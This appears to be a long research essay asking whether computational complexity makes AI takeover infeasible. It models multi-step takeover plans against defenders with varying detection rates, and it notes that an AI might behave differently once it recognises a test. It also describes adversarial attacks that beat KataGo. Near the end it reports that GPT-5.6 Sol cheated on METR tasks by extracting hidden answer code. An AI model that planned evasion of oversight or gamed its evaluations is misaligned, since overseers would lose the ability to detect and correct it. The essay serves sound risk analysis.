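An AI that knew exactly how the defenders would respond to every move would be solving a puzzle rather than playing a game. If the plan were short and the defenders' responses quick to simulate, the AI could check any candidate plan with one simulated run. That puts the problem in NP, well below chess on arbitrarily large boards in complexity.

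Finding a good-enough plan can still be hard. A gate might open for anyone who types in the two prime factors of a published number, and the attacker might know everything about the defence except those factors. As Aaronson explains, a computer can multiply two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps by the method taught in school, and in fewer by more advanced methods, but the number of steps in the fastest known way to factor an *n*-digit number is roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*.

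Planning against many opponents can also be hard even when their behavior is fully known. Condon and colleagues describe a candidate who wants to write one speech that wins as many votes as possible. Each voter is a simple machine that reads the speech from beginning to end and then accepts or rejects it, and the candidate knows exactly how every machine works. Estimating the largest number of votes any speech could win is PSPACE-hard, even to within a large factor, partly because the best speech may be exponentially long. If the speech's length were limited, the candidate could easily check a given speech by running it through every machine, but finding the best one could still be hard.

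### Opponents who move at random

*Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, showed that planning can be hard even against a defender who chooses moves at random, which is about as careless as a defender can be.

One of their examples is a traveller crossing a network of one-way roads. Roads fail at random during the journey, with probabilities that depend on where the traveller is. The traveller knows these probabilities and can change route after each failure. The problem is to find the highest chance of arrival that any strategy can achieve. The researchers proved that there are two fixed probabilities for which it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether this chance is above the higher or below the lower.

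Suppose, for illustration, that the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, and that a planner counts a strategy as adequate if its chance of success is at least 0.6. If a fast method always found an adequate strategy when one existed, the planner could use it to tell the two cases apart. Simulating the returned strategy 1,000 times would measure its chance of success to within about three percentage points, which is enough to identify the case with only a small chance of error. So unless widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong, no fast method can be relied on to find an adequate strategy for networks like these, even though testing a given strategy takes little work.

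The error in the estimate can be much larger when measured as a ratio. If the traveller has to cross ten copies of a network in a row, a best chance of 0.5 per copy gives a chance of about 0.001 of crossing them all, and 0.6 per copy gives about 0.006. The ratio between the two cases grows from 1.2 to about six. By joining copies both in sequence and side by side, the researchers proved that it is PSPACE-hard to estimate the best chance even to within a factor that grows almost exponentially with the size of the network.

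They proved a similar, weaker result for solitaire mah-jongg, in which a player removes matching pairs of tiles from a stack and uncovers hidden ones. The player faces no opponent, only the chance introduced by the shuffle. When layouts can be arbitrarily large, it is PSPACE-hard to estimate the best possible chance of winning to within a factor that grows with the number of tiles.

Human fallibility raises the chance that a given plan works, but these results show that it doesn't guarantee that a planner can find the plans that work best, or even tell whether any plan is good enough. So the sceptics can't be answered by assuming that fallibility makes adequate plans easy to find. Still, people who play mah-jongg win quite often without knowing the best possible chance of winning.

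### Worst cases and the defenders' own limits

All these theorems are about families of problems that grow without limit and methods that must work for every problem in the family, whereas an AI would face one situation of one size. Gwern gives the example of linear programming, in which a planner allocates limited resources to get the most out of them. In theory, the simplex algorithm, a standard method for it, can take an enormous amount of time in some cases, but it solves real problems in a reasonable time. Programmers also gain speed by giving up generality. Timsort, a method for sorting lists, exploits the fact that most real lists are already partly in order.

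Knowing that a problem is PSPACE-hard tells us little about how hard it is to approximate. In their paper on random opponents, Condon and colleagues note that some PSPACE-hard problems have fast methods that come within a fixed factor of the best answer. For others, a fast method can reach a given accuracy only if P = NP, or only if every problem in PSPACE has a fast solution. Which of these holds depends on the problem and on how close the answer has to be.

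A proven guarantee can also understate how good a method is. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* recounts that in the 1970s David Johnson proved that one of his algorithms always satisfies at least half as many clauses as the best setting, for clauses of any length. More than 20 years later, other researchers proved that the same algorithm, unchanged, always satisfies at least two-thirds as many.

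The limits also apply to the defenders. If an AI adopts a flawed strategy in a contest like generalised chess, some response can exploit it, but finding that response may be as hard for the defenders as perfect play is for the AI. A single simulated contest may be enough to show that a proposed defence works against a fixed plan, whereas searching all possible defences for one that works can take exponentially long. The sceptics are right that an adequate plan can leave gaps, but complexity theory does not guarantee that the defenders will find them in time.

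Complexity theory doesn't guarantee that defenders will miss a gap in a good-enough plan. The gap may be obvious, and defenders can also make do with good-enough methods. Where both sides face the same difficulty, as in chess and Go, the side with better heuristics wins. Gwern cites these games in reply to Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that people who can work on computationally hard problems need not fear for their jobs. Both games are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant, and programs already beat people at them.

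### Drawing plans at random

An AI could avoid the need for a method that always works by drawing candidate plans at random. If a share *s* of them is adequate, it needs 1/*s* draws on average, but more to be confident of success. The chance that *k* independent draws include at least one adequate plan is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

For a 95% chance, *k* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *s*), which for small *s* is about 3/*s*:

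| Share of adequate plans | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| One in 10³⁰ | about 3 × 10³⁰ |

The strongest mathematical point in favour of satisficing is that the total number of possible plans makes no difference. No theorem about worst cases contradicts this, because in a hard worst case adequate plans may be too rare for random draws to find.

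The share of adequate plans depends on how the AI produces its candidates. In chess, the moves a grandmaster considers are playable far more often than random legal moves. Defenders can also lower the share by fixing weaknesses that many of the plans rely on. Nobody has a way to measure it for takeover plans, so a guess of one in a hundred is no better supported than a guess of one in 10³⁰.

The calculation also assumes that the AI can recognise an adequate plan without trying it. In Max-3SAT, it can do this by counting the clauses an assignment satisfies. In the network of failing roads, it can run simulations because it knows the probabilities of failure. To test a takeover plan by simulation, it would need an accurate model of how governments, companies and other AIs would behave in a situation that has never occurred.

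When adequate plans are rare, most of the plans that a slightly inaccurate test approves can be inadequate. Suppose 0.1% of plans are adequate, and the AI's test approves 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 plans, 100 are adequate, and the test approves 99 of them. It also approves 999 of the 99,900 inadequate ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 approved plans, or about 9%, would be adequate.

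The AI could run a second test with the same error rates. If the tests made their mistakes independently, about 98 adequate plans and ten inadequate ones would pass both, and an approved plan would be adequate about 91% of the time. But a mistaken belief about the defenders would probably cause the same errors in both tests. If the AI underestimated how quickly a government would cut off the AI's electricity, more simulations based on that estimate would only make it more confident in a bad plan.

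### What a proof about takeover would need

Someone who wanted to turn these results into a proof that AI takeover is intractable would have to do several things that the theorems about games and clauses don't do:

1. Define takeover planning as a family of problems that can grow in size, stating what moves each side has, what each side knows and what counts as winning.
2. Prove that a fast method for takeover planning would also solve problems already known to be hard.
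3. Show that this remains true for the probability of success that an AI would accept, and for defenders as fallible as real ones.
4. Show that the situation an AI would actually face is one of the hard cases, at its actual size.

The second requirement is that the proof would have to show that every successful planner must, in effect, solve the hard problem, and couldn't settle for a rough answer or avoid the problem. Showing that a takeover would involve some hard problem, such as choosing the best route for supplies, isn't enough. A delivery company's work involves the travelling salesman problem, but the company can deliver its parcels without finding the best route.

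Even then, the proof would limit only what the AI could work out. To conclude that the defenders were safe, one would also have to show that they could carry out their part despite their own limits, and that the AI wouldn't find an adequate plan by luck or copy one from someone else.

The sceptical arguments of Naam, Adams and the physicist don't meet these requirements, though any of them might still be right about takeover. Most true claims about what people or machines can't do have no support from complexity theory.

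People who expect a takeover to be feasible also rely on premises that complexity theory doesn't provide. To make a prediction with the formula for random draws, they need to estimate what share of plans is adequate and how often the test for adequate plans is wrong. Evidence for both numbers would have to come from how flawed plans fare against real opponents.

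## What games show about flawed play that still wins

Games provide some of this evidence because researchers can separately measure how often a program beats people and how badly it does against an opponent built to exploit it. In chess, poker and Go, programs have done very well from positions, or with strategies, that a perfect opponent would punish.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

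People have almost no chance against the best chess programs on equal terms. Since 2024, the developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned by playing against itself, have therefore arranged odds games, in which the program starts without one of its pieces. Strong programs evaluate starting without a knight as losing, although nobody has proved it.

If they are right, no plan open to Leela can beat a perfect opponent, and it wins only because people make mistakes. Since every plan does equally badly against a perfect opponent, each has zero exploitability and counts as optimal, so looking for the optimal plan doesn't help Leela choose a move.

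Leela lost its first knight-odds match, against the grandmaster David Navara. The developers then switched to a neural network trained specially for odds, and nine months later it beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match against Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, described the games of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The last two rows of the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A time of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

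| Missing piece | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Knight | Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Knight | Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook | Nakamura, mid-2025 | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
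| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

Nakamura's single win at knight odds was more impressive than it looks, because other players in the world top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning a game.

More time helps people a lot. Liang won none of his ten games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, but he won one and drew three of his four slower games. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at rook odds people play about 600 rating points better with 90 minutes than with three. The estimate is rough because it compares fast games played by elite grandmasters with slow games played by much weaker players, many of them teenagers whose ratings may have lagged behind their ability.

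Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, gives the cleanest comparison of handicaps because he played many practice games at the same speed, ten minutes plus three seconds per move. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2024), Kaufman gives his score as 94% with Leela's queen missing and 28% with a rook missing. With only a knight missing, Benjamin won one game, drew 14 and lost 62, a score of about 10%. In January 2025 he played eight more games at knight odds, with an hour plus 30 seconds per move. According to Kaufman (2025), later in the same discussion, Leela did poorly in the three games of the first day and finished one game ahead over the other five. When Benjamin had ten minutes, Leela's skill easily made up for a missing knight but fell far short of making up for a missing queen. When he had an hour, it roughly made up for the knight.

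In 2026, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero's developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, came out ahead, by 20 points to 14. The games that humans won lasted more than 70 moves on average. A player with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each move would avoid one for 70 moves only about half the time (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). In the slow games that Leela started without a rook, nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on a standard computer measure, and some players lost with 90–92%.

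Critics of takeover scenarios argue that a long plan gives the attacker many chances to fail. These games show that a long contest can also wear down the side with the larger army.

But people found it much easier to avoid losing than to win. Players in the 2026 challenge noticed that Leela would usually allow a draw by repetition while it was far behind. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, replying to Kaufman, posted three blitz draws at rook odds that he had played in one night. His rating was 2082, far below Nakamura's, but he drew by blocking the position with pawns and moving his king back and forth, in one game until move 125. An AI that only draws has no decisive advantage, so defenders who just have to hold out have an easier task than players trying to win a prize. But a draw wouldn't end a conflict with an AI as it ends a game of chess.

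### Why searching deeper made Leela play worse

Leela moved almost instantly in these games, even when its opponent had an hour. More time would have made it play worse. Kaufman explains that searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". It then chooses the move that would delay defeat longest against a near-perfect opponent and passes over a trap that most people would fall into.

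In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured this effect in games that Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent. He compared the standard search with a new one that assumes the opponent is fallible.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the standard search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Both methods explore possible continuations and spend more effort on moves that have turned out well so far. When the standard search considers the opponent's replies, it keeps shifting effort towards the best ones. Joshi's search stops shifting after a set number of visits to a position and from then on picks replies in the proportions it had reached. Suppose a tempting reply had received 60% of the visits before the search showed that it loses a rook. The search still has the opponent play that reply 60% of the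 time, and it can look deeply for the best way to exploit the mistake. Joshi says the change added about 150 rating points to Leela's results in odds games against people online.

This experiment supports more directly than the match results the claim that an AI needs only an adequate plan, because it shows that getting closer to the optimum can make a plan less adequate. With the standard search, increasing the number of positions searched from 800 to 20,000 brought Leela's analysis closer to perfect play but lowered its win rate by ten percentage points. With a model of a fallible opponent, the same increase raised its win rate from 58% to 82%.

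But Leela needed a good model of its opponents. According to Marcogio9, the developers trained its network on games against another program that imitated strong human players. Even that model was slightly wrong. Tests against such programs suggested that Leela should search about 15,000 positions per move at knight odds, but 30,000 seemed to work better against real people. Kaufman didn't know why. The developers could discover this because people kept playing the odds programs, which had played more than a million games by December 2025. An AI planning a takeover would have plenty of records of human behaviour, but no earlier takeovers to check its predictions against.

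### Poker programs with large hidden flaws

The best poker programs of 2016 had a weakness in their strategies that was less obvious than Leela's disadvantage when it gives odds, which everyone can see on the first move. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five others and may bet any amount they have. The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to solve directly, so programmers solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then used that solution in the real game.

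Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, wanted to know how much such a program would lose to its best response. Nobody could compute the best response itself, so they wrote a simple opponent whose winnings give a lower bound. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
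2. After each of the program's actions, look up how often it would take that action with each possible pair, and update the probabilities. For example, suppose that a strong and a weak hand are equally likely, and that the program raises with 90% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. After a raise, the chance that it has a strong hand is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, on the assumption that neither player will bet again.

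Lisý and Bowling measured the results in big blinds. The big blind is the larger of two bets that players must make before seeing their cards, and the other is half as large. The players take turns making each bet, so a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Against the simple opponent, the four competition programs lost between about 3.3 and 5.1 big blinds per hand, at least four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

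Yet two of the four, Slumbot and Act1, had finished second and third in the main computer poker competition that year. Every match between the top three programs was decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, so the flaws were over a hundred times larger than the winning margins. Slumbot also beat Act1 head to head despite losing more to the simple opponent, so the better competitor can be easier to exploit.

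Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that avoided one flaw by distinguishing every possible hand, but still planned for only a few sizes of bet. Within its simplified game, the best possible counter-strategy could win only 0.09 big blinds per hand from it. The simple opponent won 2.4 per hand by making bets of other sizes. An AI's takeover plan could fail in the same way if it were close to optimal in the AI's model of the world but the defenders did something that the model left out.

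Lisý and Bowling's results show only that a program can do well against serious competitors while having an enormous weakness. The competitors couldn't look up how the program would play each of 1,326 possible hands, whereas the simple opponent did so after every action. Lisý and Bowling didn't test the four programs against people, and the flaws they found shouldn't be attributed to other programs that have beaten professionals. Polaris beat professionals in 2008, but at limit hold'em, a far smaller game with fixed bets. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at the no-limit game in January 2017, but Lisý and Bowling didn't measure it.

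### How a bad Go player beat KataGo

In Go, researchers found such a weakness in a clearly superhuman program. KataGo, first described in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program. Early in its development it beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network solely to beat KataGo.

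Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and started again.

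The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. At its best, the attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it, because it had learned little beyond how to exploit one opponent's mistake.

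Wang and colleagues trained the attackers in roughly this way:

1. Start with a network that knows nothing about Go, and have it play an early, weaker version of KataGo.
2. Before each of the attacker's moves, look ahead by running KataGo's network to predict its replies.
3. Adjust the attacker's network using only the positions in which it was the attacker's turn.
4. When the attacker wins often enough, move on to a later version of KataGo, or let KataGo look further ahead.

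Finding the attack required a lot of access. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked, though they didn't let the attacker see its weights. They could practise on old versions, because KataGo's developer publishes them all. KataGo didn't change during the attack, and the attacker lost only computing time when it was defeated. The successful attack used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but that is still up to about 2,000 days on a single powerful graphics chip.

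Using the weakness was much easier than finding it. Human experts learned the trick from the attacker's games, then consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. The trick also worked on other Go programs that the attacker had never played. Defenders might therefore be able to practise on one AI and use what they learned against a similar one. They might need powerful tools only to find the weakness.

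KataGo's developer tried to fix the flaw by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing attacker against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024, the developer added positions from that attack too. Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker again, and it beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo now examined 65,536 positions per move. The repairs made the attack less reliable but did not remove the weakness, which involves shapes that people handle easily.

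### Who could probe whom

These results support both sides of the argument about takeover. Poker competitors failed to exploit enormous flaws, and KataGo had been public for about three years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, so an AI might well succeed with a badly flawed plan. But once somebody could test KataGo without limit, an opponent could beat it without being better at Go, which counts against the assumption that only a more intelligent defender could stop a superintelligence.

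This evidence also applies with the roles reversed, because human defences have flaws too and an AI could probe them. The Go results would help either side more if it shared more of the attackers' advantages.

| What the attackers of KataGo had | People testing an AI | An AI testing human defences |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the opponent | The company that built the AI has one, but other defenders may not | It can copy public software, but not a government |
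| An opponent that doesn't change | The AI may learn, or behave differently in tests | Institutions change slowly, but may react to an attack they notice |
| Unlimited attempts | Only in simulation | Only on its own copies, since failures elsewhere may expose it |
| A clear result after each attempt | Nobody can be sure that a simulated takeover would have worked | Clear for a break-in, unclear for a political campaign |

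Defenders are in the best position while the developer still controls the AI. The developer can run copies of it in thousands of invented situations and look for cues that make it give itself away or act foolishly. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo would play the same way in a test as in a real game, but a hostile AI might behave differently if it recognised the test. If an AI has escaped, or a secretive rival built it, defenders would have to rely on weaknesses that it shares with AIs they can study.

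An AI looking for security holes in its own copy of a program would have most of the advantages KataGo's attackers had. It couldn't practise this way on an army's chain of command or the public's reaction to a crisis. For those parts of a plan, it would be more like a poker competitor than the simple opponent that could look up every strategy.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

People had to play the odds matches without computers, and the 2026 prize excluded anybody suspected of using one. A grandmaster who started a rook ahead and could consult a top chess program would probably win almost every time, because Leela's traps depend on mistakes that such a program rarely makes. The matches are therefore evidence about what an AI could do to unaided people. They provide little evidence against Barak and Edelman, who expect the defenders to have powerful AIs of their own.

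The rules were also fixed, so Nakamura couldn't get help from other grandmasters or switch Leela off. In a real conflict, each side could do things the other hadn't planned for, as the poker program's opponents did with their bets, and nobody knows which side would benefit more.

Chess at odds represents an AI that starts out weaker better than ordinary chess does, but even without its queen, Leela has 15 of its 16 pieces. An AI running on a few stolen servers might face far worse odds. We have no way to equate chess pieces with military strength, so we can't infer from these results how large a material disadvantage superhuman planning would overcome. The results do show that it depends on how long the opponent has to think. In a takeover lasting hours, people would have to decide quickly, like blitz players, but in one lasting years they could deliberate, consult and correct some of their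 mistakes.

Finally, games allow rematches. Xiong had a losing record after his first day against Leela and came back to win the prize. Leela lost heavily to Navara, and its developers retrained it before it met Liang. People who lost control of the world might get no second chance, and an AI caught in a failed attempt might be deleted before anybody retrained it.

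## How the odds change with more steps, detection and repeated attempts

An AI that can fail, wait and try again can succeed with a much worse plan than an AI that gets a single chance. The difference grows with the number of steps, so it is directly relevant to the sceptics' claim that limits on computation matter most for long plans that meet resistance.

### Steps and second tries

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if the earlier steps did. The whole plan then has about a 1.2% chance of success (0.8²⁰). For the plan to have an even chance, each step would need about a 96.6% chance of succeeding.

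If the AI gets two independent tries at each step, it fails a step only if both tries fail, and the chance of that is 0.2², or 0.04.

| Tries allowed at each step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.992 | 85% |

The AI is no more skilful in the last row than in the first. It has only gained the chance to correct its mistakes.

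The number of steps in a plan depends partly on how the plan is described. A step with a reliability of 0.8 could also be counted as ten smaller steps, each with a reliability of about 0.978, without changing the plan's chance of success. Listing more things that have to go right is therefore not enough to show that a plan is very unlikely to succeed, because smaller steps should usually be more reliable.

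The chance of success can also change from step to step. An AI that has acquired money, computers and helpers may find later steps easier. If the first five steps each have an 80% chance of success and the other 15 each have a 99% chance, the whole plan succeeds 28% of the time with no retries. But later steps become harder if early ones alert the defenders.

### Tries that defenders notice

A failed try may also expose the AI. Let *s* be the chance that a try succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that a failed try leads the defenders to discover the AI and end its campaign. A try can then go three ways:

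1. It succeeds, with chance *s*.
2. It fails and the defenders end the campaign, with chance (1 − *s*)*d*.
3. It fails unnoticed, with chance (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*), and the AI is back where it started.

If the AI may try as often as it likes, only the first two outcomes settle the matter. Its chance of passing the step is therefore

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*)

With *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.25, this is 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. Raising it to the power of the number of steps gives the chance for the whole plan:

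| Steps | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.25 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 55% | 31% | 11% |
| 20 | 78% | 30% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 40 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 29% | 0.2% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Long plans do badly against resistance, as the sceptics say, but length does little harm without detection. If nobody ever noticed a failure, a 100-step plan would succeed eventually, after about 125 tries. An AI has a better chance with a 100-step plan when defenders notice one in 20 of its failures than with a ten-step plan when they notice every failure.

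An AI's chance of success can depend more on whether its failures are noticed than on how often it fails. An AI that fails half its attempts, but whose failures defenders notice only 5% of the time, has a 38% chance of completing 20 steps. The chance is 36% for an AI that fails only one attempt in 20 but is caught every time it fails. Defenders could lower the first AI's chance by noticing more of its failures, and the drop could be larger than the gain from better planning.

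The formula overstates the AI's chances in several ways. It leaves out the time that extra tries take, during which the defenders may fix the weaknesses the plan relies on. It also assumes that nobody notices a successful step. If each successful step had a 2% chance of exposing the AI, 20 steps would multiply its chance of success by 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, and the 78% in the table would fall to 52%. *d* is also unlikely to stay the same, because buying computers is easier to hide than building weapons. If *d* were 0.05 for the first ten steps and 0.5 for the last ten, the plan would succeed 27% of the time.

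No one has measured *d* for a takeover. The three problems with experiments that the physicist raised (delay, mistakes and exposure) are reasons to expect a high *d* for plans that need laboratories. It may be much lower for an AI that tests an attack on its own copy of a program.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

There is better evidence about *s*, or at least about how often AI agents complete long tasks when nobody is trying to stop them. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR also calculates an 80% horizon. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the 80% horizons were four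 to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the decline. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success then declines as a radioactive substance decays. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

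2^(−*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be 0.322 (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

This pattern would arise if a long task had many parts and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task, as in the plan with one try per step. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that AI agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

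People seemed to recover better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's paper says a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% success at 12 hours, but it gets that figure by halving the chance of success each time the task length doubles, when the chance should be squared. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the correct prediction is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, and people exceeded it by even more than Ord says. He warned that the data combine people of different abilities. The least able fail first, leaving the more able, so the group's failure rate can appear to fall even if each person's rate is constant.

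### The test on Claude Mythos Preview

Results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview provide a newer test of Ord's model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the AI's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

METR's 16-hour figure for the 50% horizon is a lower bound. If the true figure is higher, the predicted 80% horizon would also be higher, and further above the measured one. With a constant failure rate, the measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, well below 16. Mythos Preview is therefore less reliable on short tasks, and more successful on long ones, than it would be with a single constant failure rate.

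Ord had already given up the constant rate in February 2026, when he accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail over time. The failure rate is constant if the curve's extra parameter, *k*, is 1, and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were about 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Mythos Preview should have an 80% horizon of about 2.4 hours, which is closer to the measurement than Ord's original prediction.

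The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated odds of success for long plans. One example is a task of 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. All three curves below give a 50% chance of success at 16 hours, and the last two also give an 80% chance at 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Curve | Chance of completing 2,000 hours of work |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | about 2 in 10³⁸ |
| Weibull, *k* ≈ 0.69 | about 4 in a billion |
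| Log-logistic, the kind METR fits | about 1.7% |

None of these is a serious forecast, because 2,000 hours is 125 times the longest task length the curves have to match. Ord says that the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Any argument from time horizons that a year-long plan is impossible, or feasible, depends mainly on the choice of curve.

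A failure rate that falls as tasks get longer doesn't show that an agent gets steadier as it works, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Its failure rate is constant within every task. But it fails nearly all the hard tasks that take ten hours, so beyond that length its success rate declines only slowly, and its overall failure rate appears to fall. Zhao shows that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve fits falling, constant and rising within-task failure rates equally well. For Mythos Preview, the ratio is 0.19 or less.

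### What happens inside a long task

Researchers have to check each step to find out whether agents get worse as they go along. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task so simple that it required no planning. They gave language models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

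Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. Its per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on. An AI can therefore fail to carry out a perfect plan even when it has all the knowledge it needs.

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to their own mistakes. They tested this by rewriting the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long record that was correct, but not with one full of errors. Asking a model to check its answers didn't entirely solve the problem. But models trained to reason at length before answering stayed about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier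 answer was wrong.

In the detection formula, this effect would lower *s* after a mistake, so a second try would be worth less than the first. Reasoning models seem to avoid this effect, at least on sums.

Sinha and colleagues also show why small gains in accuracy matter so much. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the model never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with an even chance is

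ln 0.5 / ln *p*

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, an AI has about a 50% chance of completing a plan of three steps when *p* is 0.8, about 69 steps when it is 0.99 and about 693 when it is 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 would look like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it lets the AI complete a plan about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

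Another experiment tested how many steps of addition models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps, while R1, its version that reasons first, managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so AI can now do at least this well on such sums.

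This is good evidence against the idea that a small chance of error at each step must ruin any long plan. It is weaker evidence about takeovers, because the right answer at each step never depended on what anyone else did. A program can add numbers without error, but no program reliably persuades an official or predicts a rival's response.

### Newer horizons and messier work

METR's recent measurements show rapid progress but are becoming less certain. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the margins of error of the old ones. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

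METR is short of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) found that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR didn't consider either figure a reliable measure of what the model could do.

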